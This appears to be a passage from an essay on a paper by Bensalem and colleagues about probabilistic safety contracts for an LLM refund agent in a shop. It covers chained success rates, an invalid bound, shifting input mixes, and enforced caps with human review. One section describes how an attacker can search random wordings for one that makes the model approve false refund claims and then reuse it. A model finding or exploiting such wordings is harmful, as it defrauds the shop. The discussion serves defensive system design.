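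The shop has a similar sequence. The model interprets the complaint, the scaffold reads the current balance, and the payment service sends the money. A mask on the first answer can't ensure that the money arrives. Requiring certainty at every stage wouldn't help either, because the model samples its words at random and the payment network sometimes fails. Bensalem and colleagues accept that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable where achievable.

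Suppose the model interprets 98 percent of complaints correctly. When it does, the shop's data are right in 99.5 percent of cases, and when both are right, the payment arrives in 99.9 percent. Multiplying these gives the probability that everything goes well:

```
0.98 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.974
```

Each figure is measured only in cases where the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the figures doesn't assume that failures are independent. Different teams can measure their own stages. If the trusted code is correct, an enforced assumption contributes a factor of 1, and the remaining uncertainty comes only from properties that no check can enforce.

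If the shop knows only the overall success rate of each stage, it can subtract the failure rates from 1 to get a lower bound that holds however the failures depend on each other. Bensalem and colleagues also print a second bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This isn't a valid lower bound, because it doesn't then subtract the probability that all three fail together. Suppose an attacker's message defeats all three layers in 1 percent of runs, and they otherwise always work. The true success rate is 99 percent. The first bound gives 97 percent, but the second gives 97 + 3 × 1 = 100 percent.

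### Changing inputs

A measured probability belongs to the inputs on which somebody measured it. Suppose 95 percent of the shop's complaints are simple and 5 percent complicated, and the model gets 0.5 percent of the simple ones and 10.5 percent of the complicated ones wrong. The overall error rate is

```
0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%
```

If a delivery company then damages a large shipment and complicated complaints come to make up 40 percent of the total, the error rate rises to 4.5 percent, although neither the model nor the scaffold has changed. The shop can reduce this problem by measuring the error rate for each kind of complaint and tracking how the mix changes, but it has no measured rate for a new kind of complaint.

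Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that new measurements are necessary after every change of model, and that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of the usual statistical methods. They propose contracts whose guarantee weakens gradually as the inputs move away from those tested. This requires a measure of distance between inputs, and they say no suitable measure exists for meaning. For example, "The kettle is broken" and "the kettle is not broken" differ by one word but call for different answers.

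### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the model approve a false claim every time. Ordinary customers rarely use such a wording, so the shop correctly measures an error rate of 0.1 percent on their messages. That rate doesn't apply to an attacker's messages. An attacker who tries 3,000 random wordings has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it in every later conversation.

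Testing with deliberate attacks gives a better picture, but the results cover only the attacks that the testers tried. Attackers can keep looking for what the testers missed after the tests have finished. Bensalem and colleagues treat adversarial prompts mainly as a reason why several layers may fail together, and state that their paper focuses on safety more than security. Their bounds are therefore most useful for accidents.

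An enforced limit holds no matter how an input was chosen. If the model wrongly pays at most 1 percent of customers like this one, the shop loses at most 165 cents per customer on average, because Q′ caps each loss at 16,500 cents. If an attacker makes the model fail every time, that average no longer holds, but each loss is still capped. An attacker with 100 such accounts could still take up to 1,650,000 cents, because Q′ limits each order separately. To prevent that, the shop needs another enforced limit, such as a daily maximum on total automatic refunds, with a human reviewing any refund that would exceed it.
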